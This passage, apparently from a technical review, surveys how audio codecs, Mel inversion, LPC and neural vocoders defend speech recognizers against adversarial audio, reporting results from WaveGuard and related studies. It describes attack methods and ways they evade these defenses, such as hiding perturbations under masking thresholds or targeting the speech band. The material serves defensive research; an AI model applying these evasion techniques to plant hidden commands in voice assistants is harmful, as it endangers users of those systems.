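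Two nested loops choose the quantization steps. The inner loop rounds the whole block, counts the bits needed, and enlarges the steps until the block fits its bit budget. The outer loop compares the rounding error in each band with the masking threshold. Where the error exceeds the threshold, it makes that band's step smaller and runs the inner loop again, because smaller steps need more bits. At low bit rates the two loops can reverse each other's changes indefinitely, so encoders include rules for stopping early, which leaves some of the error above the threshold.

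Finally, the encoder writes the rounded values with a Huffman code, which gives frequent values short code words. Small values are the most frequent, so coarse rounding steps, which make the values smaller, save bits. At 8 kbps, the lowest rate that MP3 allows for 16 kHz audio, a block of 576 coefficients gets 288 bits on average, so most of the coefficients have to become zero.

AAC, the successor to MP3, works the same way, with up to 1,024 coefficients per block, or 128 for sudden sounds. It can also shape the rounding error over time, which helps speech at low bit rates. Brandenburg estimates that AAC matches MP3's quality with about 70 percent of the bits. The MPEG standards fix the file format and the decoder but not the encoder, so two MP3 programs can discard different parts of the same recording at the same bit rate, and a result obtained with one encoder may not hold for another.

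### Speech codecs and Opus

A phone call can't wait for long blocks of sound, so codecs for calls mostly predict each sample from the ones before it:

$$\hat{x}_n = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\,x_{n-k}.$$

The weights $a_k$ describe the resonances of the speaker's mouth and throat, and the encoder updates them many times a second. It sends the weights and a rough description of the prediction error. In code-excited linear prediction (CELP), which the open-source codec Speex uses, this description is an entry from a list of short patterns. The encoder looks for the pattern that brings the decoded sound closest to the original, tolerating more error at frequencies where the speech is strong.

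Opus, which many internet calls use, contains two coders. SILK, which Skype developed, works by linear prediction, and CELT uses an MDCT like the one in AAC. Opus can run either alone or both together. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, expected speech codecs to make better defenses than MP3 and AAC because speech codecs are designed specifically to preserve speech. A codec that models the human throat should reproduce a perturbation badly, because the perturbation doesn't come from a throat.

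### The argument from masking

Codecs appealed to defenders because they seemed to remove the same kind of sound that attackers add. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *ADAGIO*, which presents an interactive tool for trying out audio attacks and defenses. They reasoned that codecs based on human hearing discard sound people can't hear, so they could also remove inaudible adversarial perturbations.

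The argument depends on the perturbation lying below the masking threshold, and most attacks don't put it there. Carlini and Wagner's attack limits the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech, regardless of what the speech masks at a given moment. A steady perturbation may be inaudible during a vowel and audible in the pause after it, where an encoder with enough bits preserves it like any other faint audible sound.

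Some attacks do meet the assumption that the perturbation is hidden in sound the codec treats as inaudible, and the results are not encouraging for the defender. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used MP3's masking thresholds to decide where the perturbation could go, with a parameter that set how far it could exceed them. Their attack on Kaldi succeeded up to 98 percent of the time. Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings had a word error rate of 12.61 percent, against 12.59 percent for the originals, although in direct comparisons they usually rated the originals as better sounding.

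When Schönherr and colleagues converted their adversarial recordings to MP3, the recognizer produced a distorted version of the target phrase and did not recover the original sentence. They doubted that training the recognizer on MP3 audio would solve the problem and expected it to push the attack into the audible range. That would still hinder the attacker, since people might notice the perturbation.

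The argument also assumes that a codec deletes whatever the speech masks, but often it only adds noise. Suppose the quantization step in a band is 400 and the perturbation adds 40 to each coefficient. A speech coefficient of 900 rounds to 800 with or without the perturbation, but one of 580 becomes 620 and rounds to 800 instead of 400. About one coefficient in ten jumps like this, so the average change is still about 40 and, as with rounded samples, the perturbation survives with added noise. It disappears only where speech and perturbation together stay below half a step and the whole band rounds to zero. This happens much more at 8 kbps than at music bitrates, so a codec set to sound good is a weak defense.

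Removing sounds that people cannot hear can still harm a recognizer. Most recognizers use the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, and this value drops sharply when the codec silences a faint band. Rounding a coefficient also spreads the error over the entire window from which the encoder computed it. The long window in AAC has 2,048 samples, which last 128 milliseconds at 16 kHz, while a loud sound masks only the last few milliseconds before it. The error can therefore spill into the silence before a "t" or a "k". The encoder reduces this by switching to shorter windows, but a recognizer trained on clean speech may still never have seen such patterns.

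### Early tests on sentences and commands

Das and colleagues tested MP3 and AMR, a speech codec for mobile phones, as defenses for DeepSpeech. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, chose five target phrases for each, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 100 steps without accounting for the codecs. They counted the attack as successful only if DeepSpeech's transcription matched the target phrase exactly.

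| Defense | WER, clean | WER, attacked | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 128.7 | 92.45 |
| AMR | 48.8 | 66.6 | 0 |
| MP3 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 0 |

All figures are percentages. A zero means that every target phrase came out with at least one wrong letter, not that the speaker's words were recovered. After MP3 compression, DeepSpeech still got 78 percent of the words wrong, nearly twice as many as on clean audio compressed with MP3. AMR recovered more words but added 12 percentage points to the error rate on clean speech. Das and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they found them very slow and often unable to reach a solution. Those problems applied to one method in 2018, and attackers have since found ways to optimize through a codec.

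Rajaratnam and colleagues used codecs to detect adversarial recordings. They attacked a small network that recognizes single spoken words, using the same gradient-free genetic algorithm as Yang and colleagues. They made 1,800 adversarial recordings and mixed them with 1,800 clean ones. The detector flagged a recording if the network's answer changed after compression. In the table, recall is the share of adversarial recordings that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged recordings that were adversarial.

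| Transformation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 93.7 | 70.7 |
| AAC | 95.0 | 81.2 |
| Opus | 94.5 | 81.8 |
| Speex | 93.7 | 88.5 |
| Band-pass filter | 97.3 | 40.6 |

Speex did best, as the researchers had hoped, and MP3 was the weakest of the four codecs. The precision figures hold only when half of all recordings are adversarial. Speex's two figures imply that the detector flagged about 6 percent of the clean recordings. If one recording in a thousand were adversarial, about 1.5 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

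Rajaratnam and colleagues combined the four codecs with the band-pass filter and a method that shifts sound between stereo channels. Flagging a recording when two of these six transformations changed the network's answer increased recall to 91.2 percent, with a precision of 93.5 percent. The false alarms were mostly on clean words that the network misrecognized even without any transformation. It correctly recognized only 40 percent of the wrongly flagged words, compared with 93 percent of the clean words that passed. The adversarial recordings that the detector missed had a smaller share of high-frequency perturbation. The attack had raised their mean frequency by 988 Hz on average, compared with 1,176 Hz for those that the detector caught. Rajaratnam and colleagues concluded that an attacker could evade the detector by keeping the perturbation within the frequency range of speech, and cited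 work on images in which adaptive attacks had defeated combinations of weak defenses.

### MP3 and ordinary noise

Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) studied recovery more carefully in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They trained four recognizers on the English part of VoxForge, about 130 hours of volunteer recordings, using uncompressed audio for one and MP3 files at 128, 64 and 24 kbps for the others. Each recognizer combined a CTC decoder with an attention decoder, a network that writes the transcript piece by piece and selects which parts of the audio to use at each step. The attention decoder had 70 percent of the weight.

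Their attack was the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once, looks only at its sign, and moves every input value by the same amount in the direction that increases the error. Andronic and colleagues applied it to the feature table that the network receives, with a step of 0.3:

$$\hat{x}_t = x_t + 0.3\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla(x_t)).$$

Here $x_t$ is the row of features at time t and ∇ is the gradient of the recognizer's error, summed over short stretches of the transcript. This produces an altered feature table, which they had to convert back into audio before compressing it. The feature table lacks the phase, and listeners could easily hear the artifacts of the conversion. On clean speech, the conversion raised the character error rate (CER) by only 1.3 points. The table below gives the CER in percent. The final compression was always at 24 kbps.

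| Recognizer trained on | Clean audio | Attacked features | Converted to audio | Converted, then MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 17.8 | 70.5 | 62.2 | 57.4 |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 18.8 | 72.3 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 18.6 | 71.8 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| MP3, 24 kbps | 20.2 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 55.3 |

Andronic and colleagues report that the character error rate was 19 to 21 percent lower, in relative terms, on the compressed audio than on the attacked features. More than half of this drop came from converting the features to audio, which lowered the rate by 8 to 9 points, while MP3 itself lowered it by 5 to 7 points. The error rate still averaged 38 points above that on clean speech, even though the attack took only a single step and did not take the codec into account.

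They also estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of the attacked recordings. Before compression it was below 0 dB for most of them, which means that the perturbation had more energy than the speech. After compression it was above 0 dB for most. A statistical test comparing the bar heights in histograms of the ratios before and after compression gave p = 0.039, but this is an indirect way to test for a shift in the ratios. A perturbation louder than the speech is plainly audible, so masking can't explain much of what MP3 removed here.

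In the most informative part of their paper, a control experiment, Andronic and colleagues added white, pink, brown and babble noise (overlapping voices) to clean recordings at six levels each and transcribed them with the recognizer trained on uncompressed audio. MP3 compression raised the error rate in all 24 cases. At 10 dB, it rose from 32.7 to 51.2 percent with white noise and from 35.8 to 48.2 percent with babble. They take this as evidence that MP3 reduces only adversarial noise. This fits, because an adversarial perturbation depends on an exact pattern that the codec's rounding can disrupt. Ordinary noise doesn't depend on such a pattern, so the codec's error adds to it.

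Part of the increase in errors, however, comes from the recognizer's training. At 30 dB, where there is hardly any noise, MP3 still added 7 to 10 points to the error rate. The recognizer trained on 24 kbps MP3 files made errors on 20.2 percent of the characters in such files, only 2.4 points more than the first recognizer made on uncompressed audio. So 24 kbps MP3 keeps nearly everything a recognizer needs, if it was trained on such audio. A defender who adds MP3 to an existing recognizer without retraining can expect more errors in noisy rooms, where many people use voice assistants. Hossen and Hei (2022) likewise note in *aaeCAPTCHA* that MP3 defenses often increase errors on ordinary speech.

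### Stronger attacks and other codecs

A codec's protection depends on how far the attacker goes beyond the minimum needed to fool the system. Chen and colleagues measured this on their speaker identification system with non-adaptive attacks and seven codec settings, each chosen for the best balance between clean and attacked accuracy. The table gives the percentage of recordings whose speaker the system identified correctly. The confidence columns are for their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and PGD is projected gradient descent with 100 steps and an L-infinity bound of 0.002, about 66 on the 16-bit scale.

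| Codec | Clean | Confidence 0 | Confidence 20 | Confidence 50 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MP3, variable rate | 99.6 | 87.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MP3, constant rate | 96.4 | 87.6 | 29.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AAC, variable rate | 99.8 | 89.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AAC, constant rate | 92.7 | 83.6 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| AMR | 96.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Speex | 93.8 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
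| Opus | 88.6 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 31.5 | 23.3 |

All seven codecs appear to work very well against an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds. When the attack's confidence is set to 50, the system identifies the correct speaker less than a third of the time, even with the best codec. The speech codecs hold up better than MP3 and AAC, which matches Rajaratnam and colleagues' ranking, though speaker identification and transcription use different information.

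The variable-rate settings illustrate the trade-off in the masking argument. The user picks a quality level, and the encoder uses as many bits as it needs to reach it. With these settings, MP3 and AAC hardly affected accuracy on clean recordings, but they gave no protection at confidence 20 and above, probably because an encoder that preserves the voice so well also preserves most of the perturbation.

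Hossen and Hei added untargeted perturbations to audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Here the perturbations are the defense, and the bot has to remove them. Hossen and Hei tested five kinds of preprocessing that a bot could use, including audio compression, as well as retraining its recognizer on adversarial audio. They report that most of these were largely ineffective.

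### Neural codecs and residual vector quantization

In a neural codec, trained networks replace the hand-written rules. An encoder network E turns each short stretch of audio into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A quantizer replaces this vector with entries from learned lists called codebooks, and the file stores only the positions of these entries. A decoder network G turns the entries back into audio. Developers train all three parts on large collections of recordings so that the output sounds like the input. The codec has no explicit model of masking, and what it drops depends on its training data and on which errors the training penalized.

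A single codebook that covered all sounds precisely would have to be impossibly long. EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, three widely used neural codecs, therefore quantize in stages, a method called residual vector quantization (RVQ). The first codebook gives a rough match, the second approximates what the first one missed, the third what is still missing, and so on. In the notation of Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, the process starts with $r_1 = E(x)$, and stage k computes

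$$q_k = \arg\min_{e\in C_k}\|r_k-e\|_2,\qquad r_{k+1}=r_k-q_k,$$

where $C_k$ is the k-th codebook and $r_k$ the remainder it has to approximate. After N stages the decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries and produces $\hat{x} = G(q_1+\dots+q_N)$.

A one-dimensional example shows why the number of codebooks matters for defense. The first codebook contains 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the second contains -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The value 7.3 is closest to 8, which leaves -0.7. The closest entry to that in the second codebook is -0.5, so the result is 7.5. If an attacker shifts the value to 6.9, the first codebook still gives 8, but the remainder is now -1.1 and the second gives -1.5, for a total of 6.5. The first codebook alone would have erased the attacker's change, but adding the second increases it from 0.4 to 1. More codebooks reproduce the speech better but erase fewer changes.

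The codebooks also set the bit rate. EnCodec produces 75 vectors a second and has 1,024 entries in each codebook, so each choice takes 10 bits. Six codebooks need 75 × 6 × 10 = 4,500 bits a second, a 57-fold reduction from 256 kbps. Mimi produces only 12.5 vectors a second with 2,048 entries per codebook, so its 32 codebooks together need 4,400 bits a second. EnCodec with 32 codebooks would need 24,000. The number of codebooks is therefore of little use for comparing different codecs.

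### Neural codecs against MP3 and Opus

Prescott and colleagues tested these codecs on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, spread evenly over the speakers. The recognizers were Whisper's base model and wav2vec 2.0, which takes the raw waveform as input and was trained with the CTC loss. They computed an untargeted 100-step PGD attack on the recognizer alone and applied the codec afterwards. They scaled every recording to a peak of 1, so a bound of 0.001 limits the perturbation to 60 dB below the speech peak, or about 33 on the 16-bit scale.

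Random noise within the same bound, added as a control, left Whisper's word error rate at 5.2 percent, practically the same as on clean speech, while PGD raised it to 38.5 percent. The harm therefore comes from the perturbation's pattern, not its loudness. Wav2vec 2.0 withstood the attack much better, with its error rate rising from 3.9 to 10.1 percent. The table shows the results at this bound, including PESQ scores for the audio that Whisper received. PESQ is an automatic quality score based on a model of hearing, and an unaltered recording gets 4.64.

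| Defense | Bit rate (kbps) | Whisper WER (%) | wav2vec 2.0 WER (%) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 38.5 | 10.1 | 4.12 |
| MP3 | 8 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 1.50 |
| Opus | 4.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 1.39 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 4.5 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 2.47 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 4.5 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 2.93 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 3.33 |

MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's error rate, and the neural codecs cut it to about a quarter. For wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus raised the error rate. A codec can help only when the attack does more damage than the codec, and this attack raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate by just six points. After MP3, the two recognizers had similar error rates, 19.6 and 17.5 percent, even though the attack alone had hurt one far more than the other. Most of the remaining error probably came from the codec itself. A PESQ of 1.5 is very poor, and Andronic and colleagues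 had already found that a milder 24 kbps MP3 hurt a recognizer that had not been trained on compressed speech.

Prescott and colleagues matched the bit rates as closely as they could, which favors the neural codecs. MP3 can't go below 8 kbps at this sampling rate, and the Opus standard describes a range that begins at 6 kbps, so both older codecs ran at or beyond the limits of their design. At 16 or 24 kbps they would damage the speech less but also remove less of the perturbation, and the best setting for each may lie in between. The result shows that, at such low rates, a neural codec preserves far more of the speech than MP3 or Opus while still disrupting a non-adaptive attack.

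Prescott and colleagues also varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. Against the non-adaptive attack, the error rate often followed a U-shaped curve, because the codec garbled the speech with few codebooks and preserved the perturbation with many. With random noise in place of the attack, the error rate at every codebook count stayed close to that of clean speech passed through the same codec, so the rise at high counts comes from the adversarial pattern getting through. The position of the minimum depended on the attack, and the U shape largely disappeared once Prescott and colleagues optimized the perturbation through the codec.

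## Rebuilding speech from a reduced description

Rounding and filtering return a waveform close to the original. A defender can go further by reducing the speech to a compact description and generating new audio from that alone. Neural codecs use a learned description. WaveGuard, the detection defense of Hussain and colleagues, includes two older, hand-designed ones. One records the energy in each Mel band, and the other records the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth. Either should preserve the words but little of the perturbation.

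### Mel extraction and inversion

Extraction computes the short-time Fourier transform (one Fourier transform for each overlapping window), discards the phases, pools the magnitudes into about 80 Mel bands and takes logarithms. The result is a table of the kind many recognizers start from.

A second of speech has 16,000 samples. Dividing it into 400-sample windows that start every 160 samples gives 100 windows with 201 magnitudes each. Pooling each window's magnitudes into 80 bands leaves 8,000 numbers, half the number of samples. Pooling loses the most detail at high frequencies, because neighbouring band centres are about 53 Hz apart near 1,000 Hz but about 210 Hz apart near 6,000 Hz.

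Inversion works backwards through these steps. If S is the list of magnitudes in one window and B the matrix of band weights, extraction computes m = log(BS), and the program estimates the magnitudes as

$$\hat{S} = B^{+}\exp(m),$$

where B⁺ is an approximate inverse of B. No exact inverse exists, because 80 sums cannot determine 201 magnitudes. Suppose, as a simplification, that a band just added up two frequencies. Magnitudes of 3 and 1 would give the same sum as 1 and 3, so the program would rebuild both as the same pair of values. If the attacker's whole contribution was to swap them, it would be gone.

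The program must still estimate the phases. *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2021) describes the steps of a common method, the Griffin-Lim algorithm. It starts with random phases, combines them with the estimated magnitudes, and converts the result into a waveform. It then computes the short-time Fourier transform of that waveform, keeps the new phases, replaces the new magnitudes with the estimated ones, and repeats the cycle a fixed number of times.

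This works because the windows overlap. Each audio sample lies in two or three windows, and with random phases the windows give different values for it. Converting to a waveform averages these values, so the phases become a little more consistent in every round. The final phases may still differ from the original ones. For example, multiplying every sample of a recording by -1 changes neither its magnitudes nor how it sounds, so the algorithm cannot determine from the reduced description which version to rebuild. Wu and Rajan also note that Griffin-Lim adds distortion and gives a different result from run to run.

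### Linear predictive coding

Linear predictive coding (LPC) uses the same prediction from earlier samples as the speech codecs. It treats the prediction error, e(n), as the source of the sound, which is the buzz of the vocal cords in a vowel and a hiss in an "s". Each sample is then the prediction from the p samples before it plus e(n):

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\,x(n-k) + e(n).$$

Engineers call this an all-pole filter. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz it multiplies a source component at frequency f by

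$$|H(f)| = \frac{1}{\big|1-\sum_k a_k e^{-2\pi i f k/16000}\big|},$$

which has a peak wherever the denominator comes close to zero. Two weights can produce one such peak. With a₁ = 1.86 and a₂ = -0.90, for instance, the filter resonates at about 500 Hz. Hussain and colleagues used 20 weights, enough for up to ten resonances.

The program fits the weights separately in each window of 25 milliseconds. It looks for the weights that leave the smallest average squared source, ⟨e(n)²⟩, where the brackets denote the mean over the window. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

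$$\sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\,\langle x(n-k)\,x(n-i)\rangle = \langle x(n)\,x(n-i)\rangle,\qquad i=1,\dots,p,$$

or 20 linear equations in 20 unknowns, which a computer solves directly. A new window starts every 12.5 milliseconds, so the weights amount to 1,600 numbers a second, a tenth of the number of samples.

Speech codecs also transmit a rough version of e(n), but WaveGuard discards it. It rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through each window's filter and adding up the overlapping pieces. This preserves the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another but loses the pitch of the voice, since noise has replaced the regular pulses of the vocal cords. The result should sound roughly like whispering.

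### What reaches the recognizer

Rounding to multiples of 256 moves no sample by more than 128. Mel inversion can return a waveform that differs from the original by more than the original's amplitude, for example if the rebuilt wave is upside down, and LPC returns shaped noise. The attacker's changes to individual samples therefore survive only through their effect on the band energies or the resonances, and an attacker who knows of the defense has to target those. Hussain and colleagues argue that this means altering the phonetic content of the speech, which is hard to do quietly. Their adaptive attacks needed much louder perturbations against these defenses than against rounding or filtering, and computing gradients as though LPC left the audio unchanged did not work.

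Perfect inversion of the Mel spectrogram would not protect recognizers that compute Mel features themselves, as DeepSpeech and Whisper do, if the defender used the same windows and bands as the recognizer. The rebuilt audio would have exactly the same features as the attacked recording, so the recognizer would still transcribe the attacker's phrase. Hussain and colleagues argue that inversion is far from perfect. Errors in the estimated magnitudes and phases change the features that the recognizer computes from the new audio enough to disrupt a finely tuned perturbation.

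So for a Mel-based recognizer, much of the protection comes from flaws in the reconstruction. This fits their observation that detection worked over a wide range of band counts, including settings where the pooling step discards little. They suggest that distortion from phase estimation may be the reason. A defender who switches to a more faithful inversion could therefore weaken the defense while making the audio sound better.

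### The WaveGuard test

Written as a formula, WaveGuard's rule is to flag a recording x when

$$\mathrm{CER}\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big) > t,$$

where C(x) is the transcript and t the threshold. In one example, the speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" and the attack made DeepSpeech write "browse to evil dot com". After Mel inversion, DeepSpeech returned the speaker's sentence with one letter missing. That transcript has 46 characters and the attacker's phrase has 22, so it takes at least 24 insertions to turn one into the other, whichever letters happen to match. The CER is at least 52 percent, well above the threshold of 33 percent that Hussain and colleagues used for Mel inversion on DeepSpeech.

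The defense was tested on the first 100 recordings in the Common Voice test set, the same ones Carlini and Wagner had used. The adversarial versions were made with four attacks, none of which took the defense into account.

- Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on DeepSpeech succeeded on every recording.
- A universal perturbation, also against DeepSpeech, is a single signal that disrupts whatever recording the attacker adds it to. It has no target phrase. Its samples could reach 400 on the 16-bit scale, and it succeeded on 81 percent of the recordings, counting a success when more than half of the characters changed.
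- An attack by Yao Qin and colleagues on Lingvo, a recognizer from Google, hides the perturbation where the speech masks it. It succeeded every time.
- A second attack by Qin's group on Lingvo simulates the acoustics of rooms while computing the perturbation, so that it can survive playback through a loudspeaker. It succeeded on 47 percent.

For the three targeted attacks, Hussain and colleagues picked one of four phrases at random for each recording. The phrases were "browse to evil dot com", "hey google", "hey google cancel my medical appointment" and "this is an adversarial example". Each cell of the table gives the AUC, then the percentage of recordings that the detector classified correctly. Half of the recordings were clean.

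| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Universal | Qin, masked | Qin, room-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling through 6 kHz | 1.00 / 100 | 0.91 / 88 | 1.00 / 100 | 1.00 / 100 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 / 98.5 | 0.92 / 88 | 1.00 / 99 | 0.93 / 95 |
| Shelf filters | 1.00 / 99.5 | 0.92 / 86 | 1.00 / 100 | 1.00 / 100 |
| Mel inversion, 80 bands | 1.00 / 100 | 0.97 / 92 | 1.00 / 100 | 1.00 / 100 |
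| LPC, 20 weights | 1.00 / 100 | 0.91 / 83 | 1.00 / 100 | 1.00 / 100 |

The choice of transformation hardly matters against targeted attacks. Even resampling and filtering, which use no model of speech, score at or near 100 percent. Part of this is due to tuning, because Hussain and colleagues chose the settings of every transformation except the filters by searching for the best result against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The target phrases also made the task easier. None resembles anything a Common Voice speaker was likely to say, so any transformation that breaks the phrase produces a very different transcript.

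An attacker who wanted to change only a small part of the transcript would be harder to catch. Changing "turn on the light" to "turn off the light" takes two edits in 18 characters, a CER of 11 percent. A detector with a threshold of 33 percent would miss this change even if the transformation restored the speaker's words perfectly.

The one weak result among the targeted attacks is rounding against the room-proof attack. In one example, Lingvo transcribed the attacked recording as "hey google cancel my medical appointment" before rounding and "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment" after it. The transcripts differ by six edits in 43 characters, or 14 percent, which is below the 26 percent threshold for flagging an attack with rounding on Lingvo. Qin's group had designed the perturbation to withstand changes to the sound, and most of the command survived. Mel inversion turned the same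 recording into "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment", which is useless as a transcript but different enough from the original to flag easily.

How well the speaker's words could be recovered depended mainly on the attack. Hussain and colleagues found recovery easiest with the masked attack. In their example, the attacked recording was transcribed as "hey google", and four of the five transformations returned the speaker's exact sentence, "this is no place for you". With the room-proof attack, none of the five sample transcripts was close to the original.

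Hussain and colleagues also tested whether louder perturbations would get through. They computed perturbations against the undefended DeepSpeech and then scaled them to peaks of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. At the highest level, the perturbation was 5.4 dB below the speech, with a peak more than half as high. DeepSpeech still transcribed the untransformed recordings exactly as the attacker wanted. After Mel inversion or LPC, however, between 80 and 92 percent of the characters differed from the target phrase, and the AUC stayed at 0.99.

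This looks at odds with the speaker-identification tests of Chen and colleagues, where stronger attacks defeated average smoothing and codecs without taking them into account. But those attacks were made stronger by letting the optimizer continue until the wrong answer led by a wide margin, whereas enlarging a finished perturbation only makes the same pattern louder. If the pattern contributes nothing useful to the band energies after rebuilding, a louder copy doesn't either.

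### Why the universal perturbation was hardest to detect

The detector compares the transcripts from before and after the transformation. A targeted attack makes one of them a sentence unrelated to the speech, while the universal perturbation only garbles what the speaker said. In one sample, DeepSpeech wrote "why didn't o call you back" for the clean recording and "there ae little ied ne callyuack" for the attacked one. Resampling gave "wa didn't i call you back" and LPC gave "litwoted no col yo back". All four are versions of the same sentence with different errors, so the distance between the two transcripts is smaller than in a targeted attack.

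The size of the perturbation probably contributes as well. When Hussain and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, the perturbation peaked at 81 on average, just enough for the attack to work. The universal perturbation may reach 400 because it has to work on recordings of many voices at different volumes, so it is larger than some of them require.

In the table, the detector made no mistakes on Carlini and Wagner's attack with Mel inversion, resampling or LPC, so it raised no false alarms on the 100 clean recordings. The universal perturbation was tested with the same recognizer, clean recordings and thresholds, so the detector's errors on it must all be missed attacks. It missed 16 out of 100 with Mel inversion, 24 with resampling and 34 with LPC. Some of these misses may do little harm because the perturbation had hardly affected the recording. By the success criterion above, the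 perturbation failed on 19 percent of recordings.

Wu and Rajan found a similar weakness with an attack that needs no gradients. Their program identifies the parts of a recording that are below the masking threshold and either raises them to the edge of audibility or deletes them, without trying to produce a particular phrase. WaveGuard detected these recordings less effectively than those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack or an earlier black-box attack. Because the changes aren't tuned to a particular network, they contain no precise pattern for a transformation to disrupt, and the transcript can be about equally wrong before and after the transformation.

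### Thresholds, false alarms and running time

Hussain and colleagues chose a threshold for each pair of transformation and recognizer. They used a separate set of 50 clean recordings and their adversarial versions, and picked the value that classified the most recordings correctly. The thresholds range from 32 percent for filtering to 48 percent for resampling with DeepSpeech, and from 26 percent for rounding to 48 percent for resampling with Lingvo. A defender who replaces the recognizer therefore has to set the threshold again.

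The procedure treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad and equally common. Hussain and colleagues point out that a voice assistant receives far more legitimate commands than attacks, so its false alarm rate has to be extremely low. They report that every transformation detected nearly all adversarial recordings from the two fully successful targeted attacks at a threshold that produced no false alarms on clean recordings.

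A hundred clean recordings, however, are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 3 percent, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. At that rate, someone who gives an assistant twenty commands a day would get about four false alarms a week. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 clean recordings without a false alarm.

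Short commands are a further problem that tests on whole sentences don't reveal. Changing two letters in a four-letter command such as "stop" produces a CER of 50 percent, which is above every threshold in the study, whereas one wrong letter in a long sentence barely changes the CER. Speakers whom the recognizer already transcribes poorly would probably also trigger a disproportionate share of alarms, as Rajaratnam and colleagues found with codecs.

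The rebuilding transformations are slower than the simple ones but still faster than recognition. Mel inversion took 0.57 seconds per recording and LPC took 0.78, while Lingvo took 4.2 seconds to transcribe one, longer than DeepSpeech. If the defender transcribes the original and rebuilt audio in parallel, only the transformation adds delay, which with DeepSpeech is 22 percent for Mel inversion and 31 percent for LPC. Either method more than doubles the total computation, but the defender can put WaveGuard in front of an existing recognizer without retraining it.

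Later detectors use the same rule with a different transformation. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) rebuilds the speech with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The defender adds noise to the recording, has the model remove it, and compares the transcripts of the original and rebuilt recordings by CER. A systematic search sets the threshold and the amount of noise. CER worked better than word error rate in the paper's preliminary experiments.

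### Rebuilding with trained networks

Griffin-Lim dates from 1984, and speech synthesis has since moved to vocoders, neural networks that generate a waveform from a Mel spectrogram. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) tested two of them, melGAN and waveGAN, as recovery defenses for DeepSpeech2. Developers train both against a second network that tries to tell generated speech from real speech.

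The vocoders left audible artifacts that confused the recognizer even without an attack. Mehlman and colleagues therefore had to train DeepSpeech2 further on a mix of 70 percent rebuilt and 30 percent original speech, all with added noise. WaveGuard doesn't need this extra training because a detector only needs clean speech to change less than attacked speech.

They also tried adding random noise to the Mel spectrogram before the vocoder rebuilt the audio. The attack was an untargeted white-box PGD of up to 100 steps. They remark that waveGAN gives the attacker slightly different gradients at every step, which implies that the attack took the vocoder into account. The table gives word error rates in percent on LibriSpeech. The bounds of 0.005 and 0.01 correspond to about 164 and 328 on the 16-bit scale. Each vocoder has its own baseline because the number of test recordings differed.

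| Defense | Recordings | Clean | Bound 0.005 | Bound 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 11.0 | 96.3 | 115.4 |
| melGAN | 500 | 14.8 | 89.9 | 104.0 |
| melGAN with noise | 500 | 16.0 | 47.1 | 65.6 |
| None | 100 | 12.7 | 93.7 | 113.5 |
| waveGAN | 100 | 17.6 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| waveGAN with noise | 100 | 19.2 | 29.5 | 41.0 |

Passing the speech through a Mel spectrogram gave very little protection by itself. With melGAN, the attack still made the recognizer miss nine words in ten at the smaller bound. Part of the reason may be that the perturbations were concentrated in the lower Mel bands, as Mehlman and colleagues found. Those bands are the narrowest, so the spectrogram keeps the most detail there.

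WaveGAN did far better from the same kind of description. The obvious difference is that waveGAN also takes a random noise vector as input, and Mehlman and colleagues suspect that this randomness has the same effect as the added noise. If so, part of waveGAN's advantage comes from unreliable gradients, and an attacker who averages over many random draws could reduce it, as Mehlman and colleagues found with the noisy version of melGAN. How much the noise helps is also uncertain. Most of their results used noise shaped to match the distribution of a perturbation across the bands. Equal noise in all bands gave melGAN an error rate of 25.8 percent at the larger bound, compared with 65.6 percent for shaped noise, but it did worse than shaped noise against another type of PGD attack.

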